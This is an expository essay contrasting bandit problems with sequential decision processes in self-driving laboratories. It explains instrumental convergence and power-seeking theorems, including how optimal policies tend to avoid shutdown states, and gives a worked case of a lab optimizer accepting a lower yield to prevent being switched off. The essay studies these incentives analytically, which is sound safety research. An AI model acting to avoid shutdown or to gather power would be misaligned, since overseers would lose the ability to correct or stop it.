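# Bandit Problems, Sequential Decision Processes and the Incentive to Seek Power in Automated Laboratories

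## What separates a bandit problem from a sequential decision process?

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among fixed options whose rewards do not depend on earlier choices. In a sequential decision process, actions change the state of the world, and that state determines later options and rewards. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards instead of examples of correct answers. The distinction matters in AI safety because of a well-known argument that capable optimizers will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, almost whatever their goals. That argument depends on what present actions make possible later. Many automated laboratories, however, choose experiments one at a time on equipment that returns to the same condition after each, so they seem to face a bandit problem.

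### Bandit problems

The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In the k-armed version a player faces k levers. Each lever pays a random amount, and the probability distribution behind its payments stays the same throughout. The value of lever *a* is its average payment:

q(a) = E[Rₜ | Aₜ = a]

Here Aₜ is the player's choice in round t and Rₜ is the reward that follows. The player wants the largest total reward over some number of rounds, say 1,000. A player who knew every lever's value would pull the best one every time, but this player has only estimates. Pulling the lever with the highest estimate (exploitation) earns the most on the next pull, as far as the player can tell. Trying a lever whose value is uncertain (exploration) may earn less now but may reveal a better lever for the hundreds of pulls that remain. A doctor choosing among experimental treatments for a series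 of patients faces the same choice.

This trial and error does not change the levers. After five hundred pulls of lever 3, lever 4 is still available and has the same payoffs as before.

A contextual bandit adds an outside signal before each choice. Suppose the machine changes colour whenever its payments change, so that lever 1 pays best when the machine is red and lever 2 pays best when it is green. The player can learn a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, and will do much better than someone who ignores the colours. But the player's pulls don't affect which colour comes next. In the medical case, the signal might be the next patient's age and blood tests, and treating one patient doesn't affect who comes in afterwards. If the disease is infectious, however, treatment can affect who comes in next, and the problem is no longer a bandit.

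### Markov decision processes

When actions can affect the next situation as well as the immediate reward, the chooser faces the full reinforcement learning problem, which is usually formalized as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a transition function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* and reward *r*. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

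What the optimizer maximizes is the expected return, a weighted sum of rewards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters; close to 1, a reward many steps away counts nearly as much as one now. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the policy can expect from there, and the optimal value V(s), the return under the best policy, satisfies an equation that links each state to its successors:

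V(s) = maxₐ E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

In the bracket, Rₜ₊₁ is the action's immediate reward, and γV(Sₜ₊₁) is the discounted value of the state the action leads to. This second term is the action's instrumental value.

A robot that collects empty cans shows how much the second part can matter. Its battery is either full or low. When the battery is full, the robot can search, which collects 3 cans and drains the battery. When it is low, the robot can wait for people to hand it cans, at 1 can per step, or recharge, which collects nothing and fills the battery. Starting from a low battery, waiting forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ). Alternating between recharging and searching collects 0, 3, 0, 3, ... cans, for a return of 3γ/(1 − γ²). Alternating is better whenever γ is above 1/2; at γ = 0.9 it is worth about 14.2 cans against 10. Recharging is valuable only because it leaves the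 robot with a full battery, so an optimizer with γ below 1/2 will not recharge.

A k-armed bandit is an MDP with a single state. A contextual bandit has several states, one for each signal, but the optimizer's action does not affect the probabilities of the next state. A sequential decision process therefore differs from a bandit in that actions can affect which state comes next, not in the number of states.

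### One loop of a self-driving laboratory

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes a self-driving laboratory as a system that selects, executes and analyses physical experiments on its own within a defined experimental domain. The results of one set of experiments must determine which come next, so robots alone do not qualify. King traces the design to Eve, a robot system for early-stage drug discovery that combined compound screening with machine learning. He distinguishes it from the older line of Adam, a robot that tested competing hypotheses about yeast genes. Eve's descendants mostly search a given space of conditions for good ones, so it is easy to compare their task to choosing among slot machines.

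Automated laboratories often pick the next experiment using Bayesian optimization, a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate and have no known formula. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, break the method into a cycle: gather initial data, fit a probabilistic model, score the candidate experiments, run the highest-scoring one, add the result to the data and refit the model.

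For example, a chemist may want to find the temperature and concentration that give the highest yield in a reactor, searching between 40 and 120 °C and between 0.1 and 2 moles per litre. The laboratory first does eight runs spread over that range. Software then fits a model to the eight yields, typically a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby conditions are likely to give similar yields. For every untried pair of settings, the model gives a predicted yield and a margin of uncertainty, which is small near past runs and large far from them.

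An acquisition function then combines prediction and uncertainty into a single score for each candidate. A widely used score is expected improvement. If the best yield so far is y_best and a candidate *x* would truly give f(x), the improvement is max{0, f(x) − y_best}, and the score is the average improvement over the model's predicted distribution for f(x). Suppose the best yield so far is 72%. Candidate A is close to the run that produced it, with a predicted yield of 73% and a standard deviation of 1 point. Candidate B is in an unexplored region, with a predicted yield of 70% and a standard deviation of 6 points. With normally distributed uncertainty, the expected improvement is about 1.1 points for A and 1.5 for B, so the laboratory runs B. Pumps fill the reactor, a heater brings it to temperature, an instrument measures the yield, and the result enters the database. The model updates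 and the scoring starts again. The cycle ends when yields stop improving or reach a target.

The standard formulation of this loop contains an assumption that is easy to miss. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write the result of experiment *i* as

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where εᵢ is noise. The yield depends on the settings of run *i* and on chance. There is no term for run *i* − 1. If a robot drains the reactor, washes it and refills it from fresh stock before every run, that may be close to the truth: 90 °C and 0.5 moles per litre will have the same distribution of yields on run 50 as on run 5, whatever happened in between, and both settings will still be on offer. Each pair of settings is then an arm of a bandit, and the laboratory has a stateless loop.

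The bandit model is not a perfect fit. The arms form a continuum, so one run gives information about neighbouring arms, whereas a pull on an ordinary slot machine gives none about the others. The chemist also usually cares more about having the best recipe at the end of the campaign than about the total yield along the way. Even so, each run adds data and updates the software's model but leaves the reactor and its chemistry unchanged for the next run.

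Real equipment can break the assumption through carry-over, in which one experiment changes the outcome or availability of a later one. For example, a hot run may leave residue that a cooler run would not have left. Wakabayashi and Otsuka list equipment drift among the ways in which materials laboratories depart from the textbook setting, but drift alone need not turn a bandit into a sequential process. A lamp that fades with time changes every later result regardless of which experiments the optimizer picks. Carry-over depends on plumbing and cleaning, so the same software can run on a reactor with it or without it.

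### The instrumental convergence claim

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a more careful version called the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, stable goals, better cognition, better technology and resources. An agent may pursue these because they help it reach its final goals, even if it does not value them for their own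 sake.

Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". An agent that still exists later can act for the goal then, so it has a reason now to keep existing. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a shorter version of the reasoning, using a machine whose goal is to play good chess. If being turned off means playing no chess, the machine should try to stay on; if more resources mean better chess, it should try to get more. Neither conclusion follows without the factual premise about how being off or having more resources affects later play.

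A task can reset after every round and still not be a bandit problem. The chess machine's pieces return to their starting squares after every game, much as the reactor is washed after every run, but whether the machine is on carries over from one game to the next. If it loses power during game 10, it doesn't play game 11. In a strict bandit problem, nothing like this can happen. The definition guarantees a next round with the same levers and the same odds, and no lever makes the player more capable or keeps the player in the game.

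Bandit problems, in which choices change nothing later, do not refute the instrumental convergence thesis as Bostrom words it, because he claims it holds in a wide range of situations, not all of them. He also names conditions under which instrumental reasons weaken or vanish. For example, an agent that discounts the future very heavily has less reason to invest in new technology, and in formal models, information that will never affect a decision has no value. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves its results for MDPs, where actions can lead to states with more or fewer options. An optimizer that starts with a freshly washed reactor may therefore fall outside both Bostrom's informal argument and the theorems, depending on whether the strict definition of a bandit problem really describes the laboratory.

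### No carry-over and no foresight

An optimizer might not act to increase later reward, either because its environment is one where its actions don't affect later reward or because the optimizer itself gives later reward no weight. These two causes are easy to confuse because they can produce identical behaviour in a bandit problem.

The can-collecting robot separates them. At γ = 0 it stands next to its charger with a low battery and waits for cans, because recharging earns nothing on the next step. The battery still governs what the robot can do tomorrow, so the process is sequential, and only the optimizer is short-sighted. Now put a player with γ = 0.99 in front of slot machines whose average payments the player already knows. This player cares a great deal about the future and pulls the best lever every time, exactly as a player with γ = 0 would. Patience makes no difference because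 every choice leads to the same future. (If the payments are unknown the two can part ways, since the patient player has a use for exploration.)

The reactor loop described above has both features. Washing removes the carry-over, and expected improvement scores a candidate only by how far that one run might beat the best result so far, ignoring what the run would make possible afterwards. Candidate B was chosen only for its own chance of a high yield. A long history of unremarkable behaviour in such a laboratory is weak evidence about what the optimizer would do elsewhere, because either feature alone could explain much of that behaviour.

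Carry-over between runs and planning ahead can each occur without the other. A worn seal or a skipped wash introduces carry-over without any change to the code. An engineer might also replace expected improvement with a planner that looks ten experiments ahead, without changing the equipment. If the reactor resets cleanly between runs, the new planner's effects on it still can't outlast a run. But if hot runs leave residue, the planner could start choosing experiments partly for how they leave the vessel.

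## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and where do they need states?

The power-seeking theorems concern Markov decision processes in which some actions leave more futures open than others. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, then under certain conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the second. Shutdown usually leaves only one future, so similar reasoning shows that, in a precise sense, optimal policies tend to avoid it. These results all compare what an agent can reach from different states or after different actions, so they apply only when actions can change the state.

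The theorems hold an MDP's states, actions and transition probabilities fixed and let the reward function vary. Here, a reward function R gives each state *s* a number R(s), which the optimizer collects whenever it is in that state. The theorems are about how many reward functions would make a given action the best one, so they don't require knowing which reward function the optimizer has.

### Visit distributions

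The following example does not come from the paper. A laboratory has just prepared a sample. It can finish the sample at once, which leads to one final outcome, or hold it in storage for one step and then give it any of nine final treatments, each with its own outcome. Once the process reaches a final outcome, it stays in that state and collects its reward at every later step. There are twelve states: the new sample, the finished sample, the held sample and the nine treated samples.

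Turner and colleagues describe a possible future by its visit distribution, which records how much time a policy spends in each state, with later time discounted:

f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)]

The sum starts at t = 0, and e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state at time *t* and a 0 for every other state. At γ = 0.9, finishing the sample gives 1 discounted visit to the new sample and 9 to the finished one. Holding it and then choosing treatment 4 gives 1 discounted visit to the new sample, 0.9 to the held sample and 8.1 to the outcome of treatment 4. Both lists add up to 10 because every visit distribution adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

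We get a policy's value by multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding the results. Suppose the rewards are 0.5 for the new sample, 0.6 for the finished one, 0.2 for the held one and 0.8 for the outcome of treatment 4. Finishing then has a value of 0.5 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.9, and holding for treatment 4 has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 8.1 × 0.8 = 7.16.

The paper formalizes the options open in a state s as F(s), the set of all visit distributions available from s. Reachability first matters here. F(s) has one member for the finished sample, nine for the held sample and ten for the new sample. Some members of F(s) can never be the uniquely best choice. For example, if an agent could stay in either of two states, alternating between them would never beat staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such visit distributions dominated and can ignore them in the theorems.

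### POWER

In one prominent philosophical account, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number by taking the optimal value of a state under each of many reward functions and averaging. The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward of the present state, over which the optimizer has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their definition of POWER corrects both:

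POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the optimal value, and the average is over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards after the present one. The factor in front rescales the total to an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward in the laboratory example is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and let r_F be the reward of the finished sample. The finished sample's optimal value is r_F/(1 − γ), because the process can only stay in that state. Subtracting r_F leaves γr_F/(1 − γ), and rescaling by (1 − γ)/γ gives r_F. This averages 1/2, so the finished sample has POWER 1/2.

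For the held sample, the best plan collects the held state's reward, r_H, now and the largest of the nine treatment rewards, M, at every later step. Its value is r_H + γM/(1 − γ). Subtracting r_H and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M. The largest of *n* uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so the held sample has POWER 9/10. Neither figure depends on γ.

Counting reachable states doesn't always give the right answer, as the paper's running example shows. In it, an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down, and can't reverse its choice. Each room has an entry and two further states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of these or move between them. The left room is the same except that the agent can't stay in one of the two and must leave before returning. If it starts in the left-hand state where it can stay but prefers the other, it can be in the preferred state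 only every second step. With uniform rewards, Turner and colleagues calculate that the starting state has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. The matching state in the right room leads to the same number of states but has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate.

POWER is highest in a state from which the optimizer can reach any state in one step and then stay there (proposition 5.4). When γ is close to 1, POWER is nearly equal in two states that can reach each other in one step (proposition 5.5).

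An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. For example, holding the sample seeks more POWER than finishing it. The definition only compares actions, so it sets no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking in itself.

### How often holding is the best choice

High POWER does not by itself make a state worth going to. That takes a separate calculation, which for the sample is short. From the next step on, the two choices are worth

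finish: r_F/(1 − γ)

hold: r_H + γM/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that holding is better when

(1 − γ)r_H + γM > r_F

The left side is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Since r_F is uniform and independent of the rest, the probability that it falls below any such number is the number itself. The probability that holding is optimal is therefore the average of the left side:

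P(hold) = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 9/10 = 0.5 + 0.4γ

At γ = 0 this probability is 0.5, because the optimizer compares only the reward of the held state with that of the finished state, and each is equally likely to be higher. At γ = 0.5 the probability is 0.7, and it approaches 0.9 as γ approaches 1. This limit is the chance that the best of ten permanent outcomes is one of the nine that require holding.

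If only one of the nine treatments remains, the held sample can still be treated later, but M is now a single uniform draw with an average of 1/2. The probability becomes (1 − γ)/2 + γ/2, which is 0.5 at every discount rate. Caring about the future is therefore a reason to hold the sample only if holding it makes more outcomes reachable.

### What "most reward functions" means

This comparison assumes uniform and independent rewards, and a different assumption can reverse it. If the only possible reward function assigns 1 to the finished sample and 0 to everything else, the finished sample has POWER 1, the held sample has POWER 0, and finishing is certain to be optimal. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim that held for any distribution.

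They got one by permuting rewards. A permutation keeps the same list of reward values but changes which state gets which value. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by permuting it. The reward function that pays 1 for the finished sample and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of twelve, one for each state that could receive the 1. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, finishing is better in one of the twelve, where the 1 goes to the finished sample. Holding is better in the ten where the 1 goes to the held sample or to one of the nine treatments. When the 1 goes to the new sample, the choice makes no difference.

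In the paper's sense, a statement such as "holding is better than finishing" is true for "most" reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations make holding strictly better as make finishing strictly better. The same definition covers distributions over reward functions, whose orbits come from permuting every reward function in the distribution in the same way.

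The proofs use a single swap of rewards to reverse every unfavourable case, instead of checking permutations one by one. For example, consider the claim that the held sample has more POWER than the finished one. Suppose a distribution favours the finished sample, so that the finished sample's average reward exceeds the average of M. Swapping the rewards of the finished sample and treatment 1 lets the held sample reach the high reward and leaves the finished sample with a lower one, so the comparison flips. Different distributions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours the finished sample has its own partner that favours the held sample. At least as many distributions therefore favour the held sample as favour the finished one. The argument works because the held sample can reach an outcome that stands in for the finished sample, as well as eight others.

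"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech because it allows a tie. The paper needs an extra condition to rule out a tie in every orbit, usually that the better-placed action has some non-dominated future with no counterpart among the other action's futures. The count also gives each permutation equal weight, although, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, designers are likelier to specify some reward functions than others. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that little can be inferred from such counts about how any particular agent will behave.

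### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 applies the swapping argument to a choice between two actions, *a* and *a′*, in a state *s*. Its main condition is that the visit distributions available after *a* contain a copy of those available after *a′*. A copy is the same set with the labels of some pairs of states exchanged. On the map with two rooms, the right room contains a copy of the left because the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, once each state is relabeled as its mirror image. In the right room, the agent can also stay in a state whose mirror image doesn't allow it to stay.

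Given a copy, the proposition draws two conclusions, each with a further condition on what can be reached.

- Action *a* seeks more POWER than *a′* for most reward distributions, at every discount rate, provided that the agent can't return to *s* after taking *a′*. If the agent could walk back out of the left room, the right room would still be reachable from there. Comparing only what is inside the rooms would then understate the POWER of going left.
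- Action *a* is optimal for at least as many permutations as *a′*, again at every discount rate, provided that from *s* the agent can get to the states beyond *a* and *a′* only by taking one of those two actions (or an action with identical effects). The proof exchanges rewards between the two regions and needs the value of every other action to stay the same. If a third door also led into the left room, the exchange would change what that door was worth, and it might become the best choice.

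Turner and colleagues describe a possible application in which a robot crosses a room containing a vase. Breaking the vase strictly reduces the robot's options, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

The copy condition is demanding, and the laboratory sample does not meet it. Finishing leads straight to a permanent state, whereas every plan that involves holding spends a step in storage first, so no relabelling can turn one kind of future into the other. This can change which choice is usually optimal. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, holding was optimal with probability 0.7. But if the twelve rewards are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, each falling short of 1 by a tenth as much as the one before, finishing is optimal at the same discount rate in 28 of every 55 permutations, a narrow majority. A plan that involves holding needs a high reward both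 in storage and in the final treatment, and with rewards like these one poor result outweighs everything else.

The proposition applies if the laboratory is changed slightly so that the sample can remain in storage indefinitely. One of the futures open after holding is then to stay in storage for good. Swapping the labels "held" and "finished" turns this future into the one in which the sample is finished for good, so the futures open after holding include a copy of the one that follows finishing. Holding is therefore optimal for at least as many permutations of the rewards as finishing is, at every discount rate, including for the awkward list of rewards.

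### Larger sets of end states, and shutdown

Theorem 6.13 avoids the difficulty with delays by looking only at the long run. As γ approaches 1, what happens in the first few steps matters less and less compared with what goes on forever. Turner and colleagues define a recurrent state distribution as the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the limit:

d = lim (1 − γ) f(γ), as γ → 1

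The sample has ten of these, one for each permanent outcome. None of them includes the held state, because a single step in storage is a vanishing share of an endless process. A policy is average-optimal if it maximizes the long-run average reward per step.

The theorem compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, reachable from the same starting state. D must contain a copy of D′, and the two sets must share no states with any other such distribution that could be uniquely best. Average-optimal policies then end up in D for at least as many permutations of a reward function as they end up in D′. Both requirements concern reachability. The first gives every reward function that favours D′ a partner that favours D, and the second prevents the exchange of rewards from raising or lowering the reward of a third destination.

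In the laboratory, D is the set of nine treatment outcomes and D′ contains only the finished sample. If the permanent outcomes all have different rewards, then in nine tenths of the permutations the best outcome is one of the nine that holding can lead to. This is true whatever the rewards are, including the list for which finishing was narrowly favoured at γ = 0.5.

Corollary 6.14 covers the case where D′ is a single state in which the agent can stay. If the agent can reach another such state, average-optimal policies for most reward functions end up somewhere other than the first. If it can also reach a third, the result can't be a tie in every orbit. The corollary applies to any one such state, however harmless. For example, an average-optimal robot tends not to stay forever at one particular spot in a room, though it may well pass over that spot.

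Shutdown is different because an MDP often represents it as a terminal state, which leads only to itself. An agent that enters this state stays there, so it must avoid shutdown to end up anywhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such environments, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, keeping its rules but not its scoring. In the position they consider, moving left means running into a ghost and entering a "game over" state that never changes. Moving right keeps thousands of long-run patterns within reach. For most reward functions, not going left is average-optimal, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the game's usual score. If every move led to the same set of permanent patterns, the argument would not favour any move.

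The corollary covers only γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. The paper leaves to future work a corresponding result for the probability that an action is optimal.

### Where the theorems stop

Each of these conditions is sufficient but not necessary. At γ = 0.5, the sample does not meet the copy condition of proposition 6.9, yet with uniform rewards the optimizer still has a 70% chance of preferring to hold it. An environment that fails the conditions may therefore still give an optimizer reason to keep its options open, and ruling that out requires a separate argument.

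Going to the state with more POWER can also be the wrong choice for most reward functions. The post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, which corrects an early interpretation of the results, describes a student choosing among three careers. College leads to two of them. Trade school leads to the third, and a student who finishes it can still go to college. Trade school has more POWER because it keeps all three careers open, while college keeps only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best and nothing else carries a reward, two students in three should go straight to college. In a similar environment in Appendix B of the paper, going to the state with a POWER of 3/4 is optimal for one third of reward functions, and going to the state with a POWER of 2/3 is optimal for the other two thirds.

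The detour is possible because everything available from college is also available by way of trade school. When the branches of a fork instead lead to disjoint sets of end states, and one set contains a copy of the other, the branch with the larger set tends to have more POWER and to be average-optimal. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

The results also assume a finite environment that the optimizer can observe completely, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Few real tasks or trained systems meet these conditions. POWER itself also assumes optimality, which can overstate what an agent is able to do. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person therefore has the power to win. In a more extreme case in Appendix C, a state has an astronomically large number of actions, and all but two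 lead to the same outcome. The state formally offers three outcomes, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find two of them. A neighbouring state with two easily found outcomes gives that agent more practical control. The paper also sketches a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the main argument to many non-optimal procedures that are retargetable, meaning that permuting their objective can redirect their choices.

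Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points to two further assumptions behind theorems of this type. The theorems assume that the agent maximizes, or has been trained to maximize, a discounted sum of rewards received at separate times, and they assume a good deal about the situations the agent faces. They can therefore give only limited support to a claim like Bostrom's, which covers a wide range of goals and situations.

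Turner and colleagues conjecture that, at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They present this as an extrapolation. Their theorems contain no other agents, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

### Trained agents

A count over all permutations does not reflect that training favours some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked how much of the result holds for only those goals that fit an agent's training. They treat a learned goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one the trainers used. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

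*CoinRun*, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, shows why this set can be large. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so running to the coin looked the same as running to the end, and both goals are compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never encountered in training and give it the option of shutting down. They assume that the agent cannot reach any training state from this new one. Training therefore does not constrain the rewards of the shutdown state or of any other state the agent could still reach. Swapping those rewards leaves the goal compatible with training, so the counting argument still applies within the smaller set of training-compatible goals.

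Krakovna and Kramar also model shutdown differently from Turner and colleagues. In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent receives a terminal state's reward at every later step, so shutdown is very attractive under a goal that assigns it a high enough reward. In Krakovna and Kramar's, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but its alternatives include recurrent states, which it can visit repeatedly. If the expected discounted number of visits to a recurrent state is greater than one, swapping that state's reward with the shutdown state's turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. With *n* such recurrent states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, excluding goals that are indifferent.

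In the laboratory example, suppose the finished sample gives reward only once, while the treatment outcomes still give reward at every step after the sample reaches them. Krakovna and Kramar leave the first step after the choice undiscounted, so the discounted visits to a treatment outcome add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ). This exceeds 1 whenever γ is above 1/2. All nine outcomes then qualify, and holding is optimal for at least nine tenths of the permutations that favour one choice or the other. When the finished sample gave reward forever and rewards were uniformly distributed, the probability that holding was optimal came close to nine tenths only as γ approached 1.

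Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like later work to relax. The agent must learn a goal during training, and training must select that goal at random from the compatible set. States and actions must be finite in number, rewards can't be negative, and the discount rate must be high. The new situation must also be cut off from everything the agent saw in training. Moving from a count of goals to a prediction about an agent depends heavily on random selection. If training tends to produce simpler goals, or goals closer to the intended one, the share of compatible goals that favour staying on may differ from the share of trained agents that would stay on.

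## Why does a true bandit give no reason to seek power?

In a true bandit problem, every arm leads to the same future, so what happens later gives no reason to prefer one arm over another. An optimizer that knows each arm's average reward should therefore pull the arm with the highest one. This follows from the definition of a bandit, without the power-seeking theorems, and holds for every reward function and discount rate. The argument assumes the averages are known because pulling an unfamiliar arm may also be useful for the information it gives.

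### Why the theorems do not settle the question

The conditions that Turner and colleagues give in their power-seeking theorems are sufficient but not necessary. The theorems need states that actions can change, and a bandit has none, but this alone does not show that a bandit gives no incentive to seek power. For example, the laboratory sample fails the copy condition, yet holding it can still be the better choice more often than not.

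A bandit also fits awkwardly into the theorems' framework, which attaches rewards to states. In an MDP with only one state, every arm would earn the same reward. To give the arms different rewards, we can represent each arm as a state. Pulling arm 3 then takes the optimizer to state 3, where it collects arm 3's reward and can again pull any arm.

Proposition 6.9 does not cover this version if there are three or more arms. Its result about optimal actions requires that the optimizer can reach the states that two actions lead to only by taking one of those actions. In this version, an optimizer that skips arms 3 and 7 now can pull either of them on the next round. The proposition's result about POWER requires that the optimizer can't return after taking one of the actions, but in a bandit it always can. Showing that this version gives no incentive to seek power therefore requires a separate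 proof.

### The direct argument

The total value of pulling arm *a* in state *s*, and playing as well as possible afterwards, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(S′) | s, a]

Here r(s, a) is the arm's average immediate reward and S′ is the next state. The second term is the arm's instrumental value. In a bandit, the pull has no effect on which arms are available next or on what they pay, so this term is the same number for every arm. If we call that number C, the difference between two arms is

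Q(a) − Q(b) = (r(a) + C) − (r(b) + C) = r(a) − r(b)

The future cancels. An arm's instrumental value relative to the other arms is zero, and only the immediate rewards can separate them.

In a reactor that resets cleanly between runs, suppose recipe A yields 80% on average, for a reward of 0.8, and recipe B yields 60%, for a reward of 0.6. At γ = 0.9, the best possible future is worth 7.2, so A has a total value of 8.0 and B has 7.8. At γ = 0.99, the best possible future is worth 79.2, and the totals are 80.0 and 79.8. The future is worth eleven times as much at the higher γ, but A's lead is 0.2 in both cases.

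The proof holds whatever the rewards are for. An optimizer rewarded for low yields would choose B instead of A, again only because of the immediate reward. The proof also holds even if the optimizer chooses badly later. If its software chose recipes at random from the next run onwards, C would be smaller but still the same after A as after B.

This makes the result stronger in one respect than the theorems about power-seeking. Those theorems count reward functions, and it remains unclear how much can be inferred from the count about any particular system. The direct argument holds for every reward function, so it doesn't matter which ones designers or training processes are likely to produce. But it requires that the current choice have no effect on later options or rewards, which is a demanding premise about the environment.

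### POWER in a ten-armed bandit

The measure of POWER gives the same answer. Ten arms can be modeled as ten states, each reachable from every other in one step, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Wherever the optimizer starts, its best plan is to move to the state with the largest reward, M, and stay there. As with the held sample, POWER is then the average of M, which is 10/11, or about 0.91, in every state and at every discount rate.

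This is also the highest POWER that any state could have with these rewards. Proposition 5.4 of Turner and colleagues' paper caps a state's POWER at the average of the highest reward in the environment. Every state of a ten-armed bandit reaches this cap, because any arm is one step away and the optimizer can keep choosing it.

By this measure, a bandit optimizer has plenty of power, since it fully controls which of the ten rewards it receives. But it cannot gain or lose any of that control, because its POWER is 10/11 after every possible pull.

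### Changing conditions and the off switch

The argument extends to contextual bandits, in which an outside signal changes what the arms pay. Suppose a supplier delivers either pure or impure starting material before each run, and a pure delivery makes another pure one more likely. The optimizer's prospects are better after a pure delivery, so states can differ in value and in POWER. But the choice of recipe has no effect on the supplier. Within each context, the future is worth the same whichever recipe the optimizer picks:

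Q(c, a) = r(c, a) + γE[V(C′) | c]

The expected value of the next context, C′, depends on the present context *c* but not on the arm *a*. The optimizer would do better with a pure delivery next time, but no recipe makes one more likely, so it should choose the best recipe for the material it has.

A similar point applies to shutdown. Suppose a technician switches the loop off after 100 runs. Without discounting, recipe A's reward of 0.8 per run yields 80 over the whole campaign, but only 8 once ten runs remain. A campaign of 200 runs would yield 160. More time is therefore valuable under this objective, as Omohundro's chess example suggests. But the number of runs left falls by one after every run, whichever recipe the optimizer chooses, so it can't obtain more time.

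Suppose instead that the shutdown date is random, with a 1% chance of shutdown after every run, whichever recipe the optimizer chooses. The loop will last 100 runs on average, and A is still the better recipe by 0.2.

The calculation changes if, on a single run, choosing recipe B would prevent the shutdown that might otherwise follow. If the loop continues, the future is worth 80. Recipe B is then worth 0.6 + 80 = 80.6, while A is worth 0.8 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.0, so the optimizer should accept a lower yield to stay on. Its objective and discount rate have not changed, but this is no longer a bandit problem because the choice of arm now affects whether there is a next round.

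### A bandit learner can be retargetable

A result by Turner and Tadepalli, who extended the power-seeking argument to retargetable procedures, seems to conflict with all this. They prove that an ordinary bandit learner is retargetable, and they claim in their paper's title that retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power, so a bandit learner might appear to have that tendency too.

Their example has five arms, each with a fixed payment that the learner doesn't know in advance. The learner gets 100 trials and uses a rule called ε-greedy. On most trials it pulls the arm with the highest estimated payment, but with a small probability ε it tries one of the other four at random. Each result replaces the previous estimate for that arm, so one pull is enough to learn what it pays. After training, the learner always chooses the arm with the highest estimate. The chance that it has found the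 best arm by then is at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

With ε = 0.1, for instance, this is about 92%.

Turner and Tadepalli divide the arms into two groups, with arm 1 in the first and arms 2 to 5 in the second. If a set of rewards makes the learner likely to settle on arm 1, swapping the rewards of arms 1 and 2 makes it likely to settle on arm 2 instead. Swaps with arms 3, 4 and 5 work the same way. Each set of rewards that favours arm 1 therefore has four partners that favour the second group, and no partner is counted twice. This is what it means for the learner to be "4-retargetable" from the first group to the second.

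If the five payments are all different, there are 120 ways to assign them to the arms. The highest payment goes to arm 1 in 24 of these and to one of the other four arms in 96, which is four times as many. The learner therefore tends to choose an arm other than arm 1.

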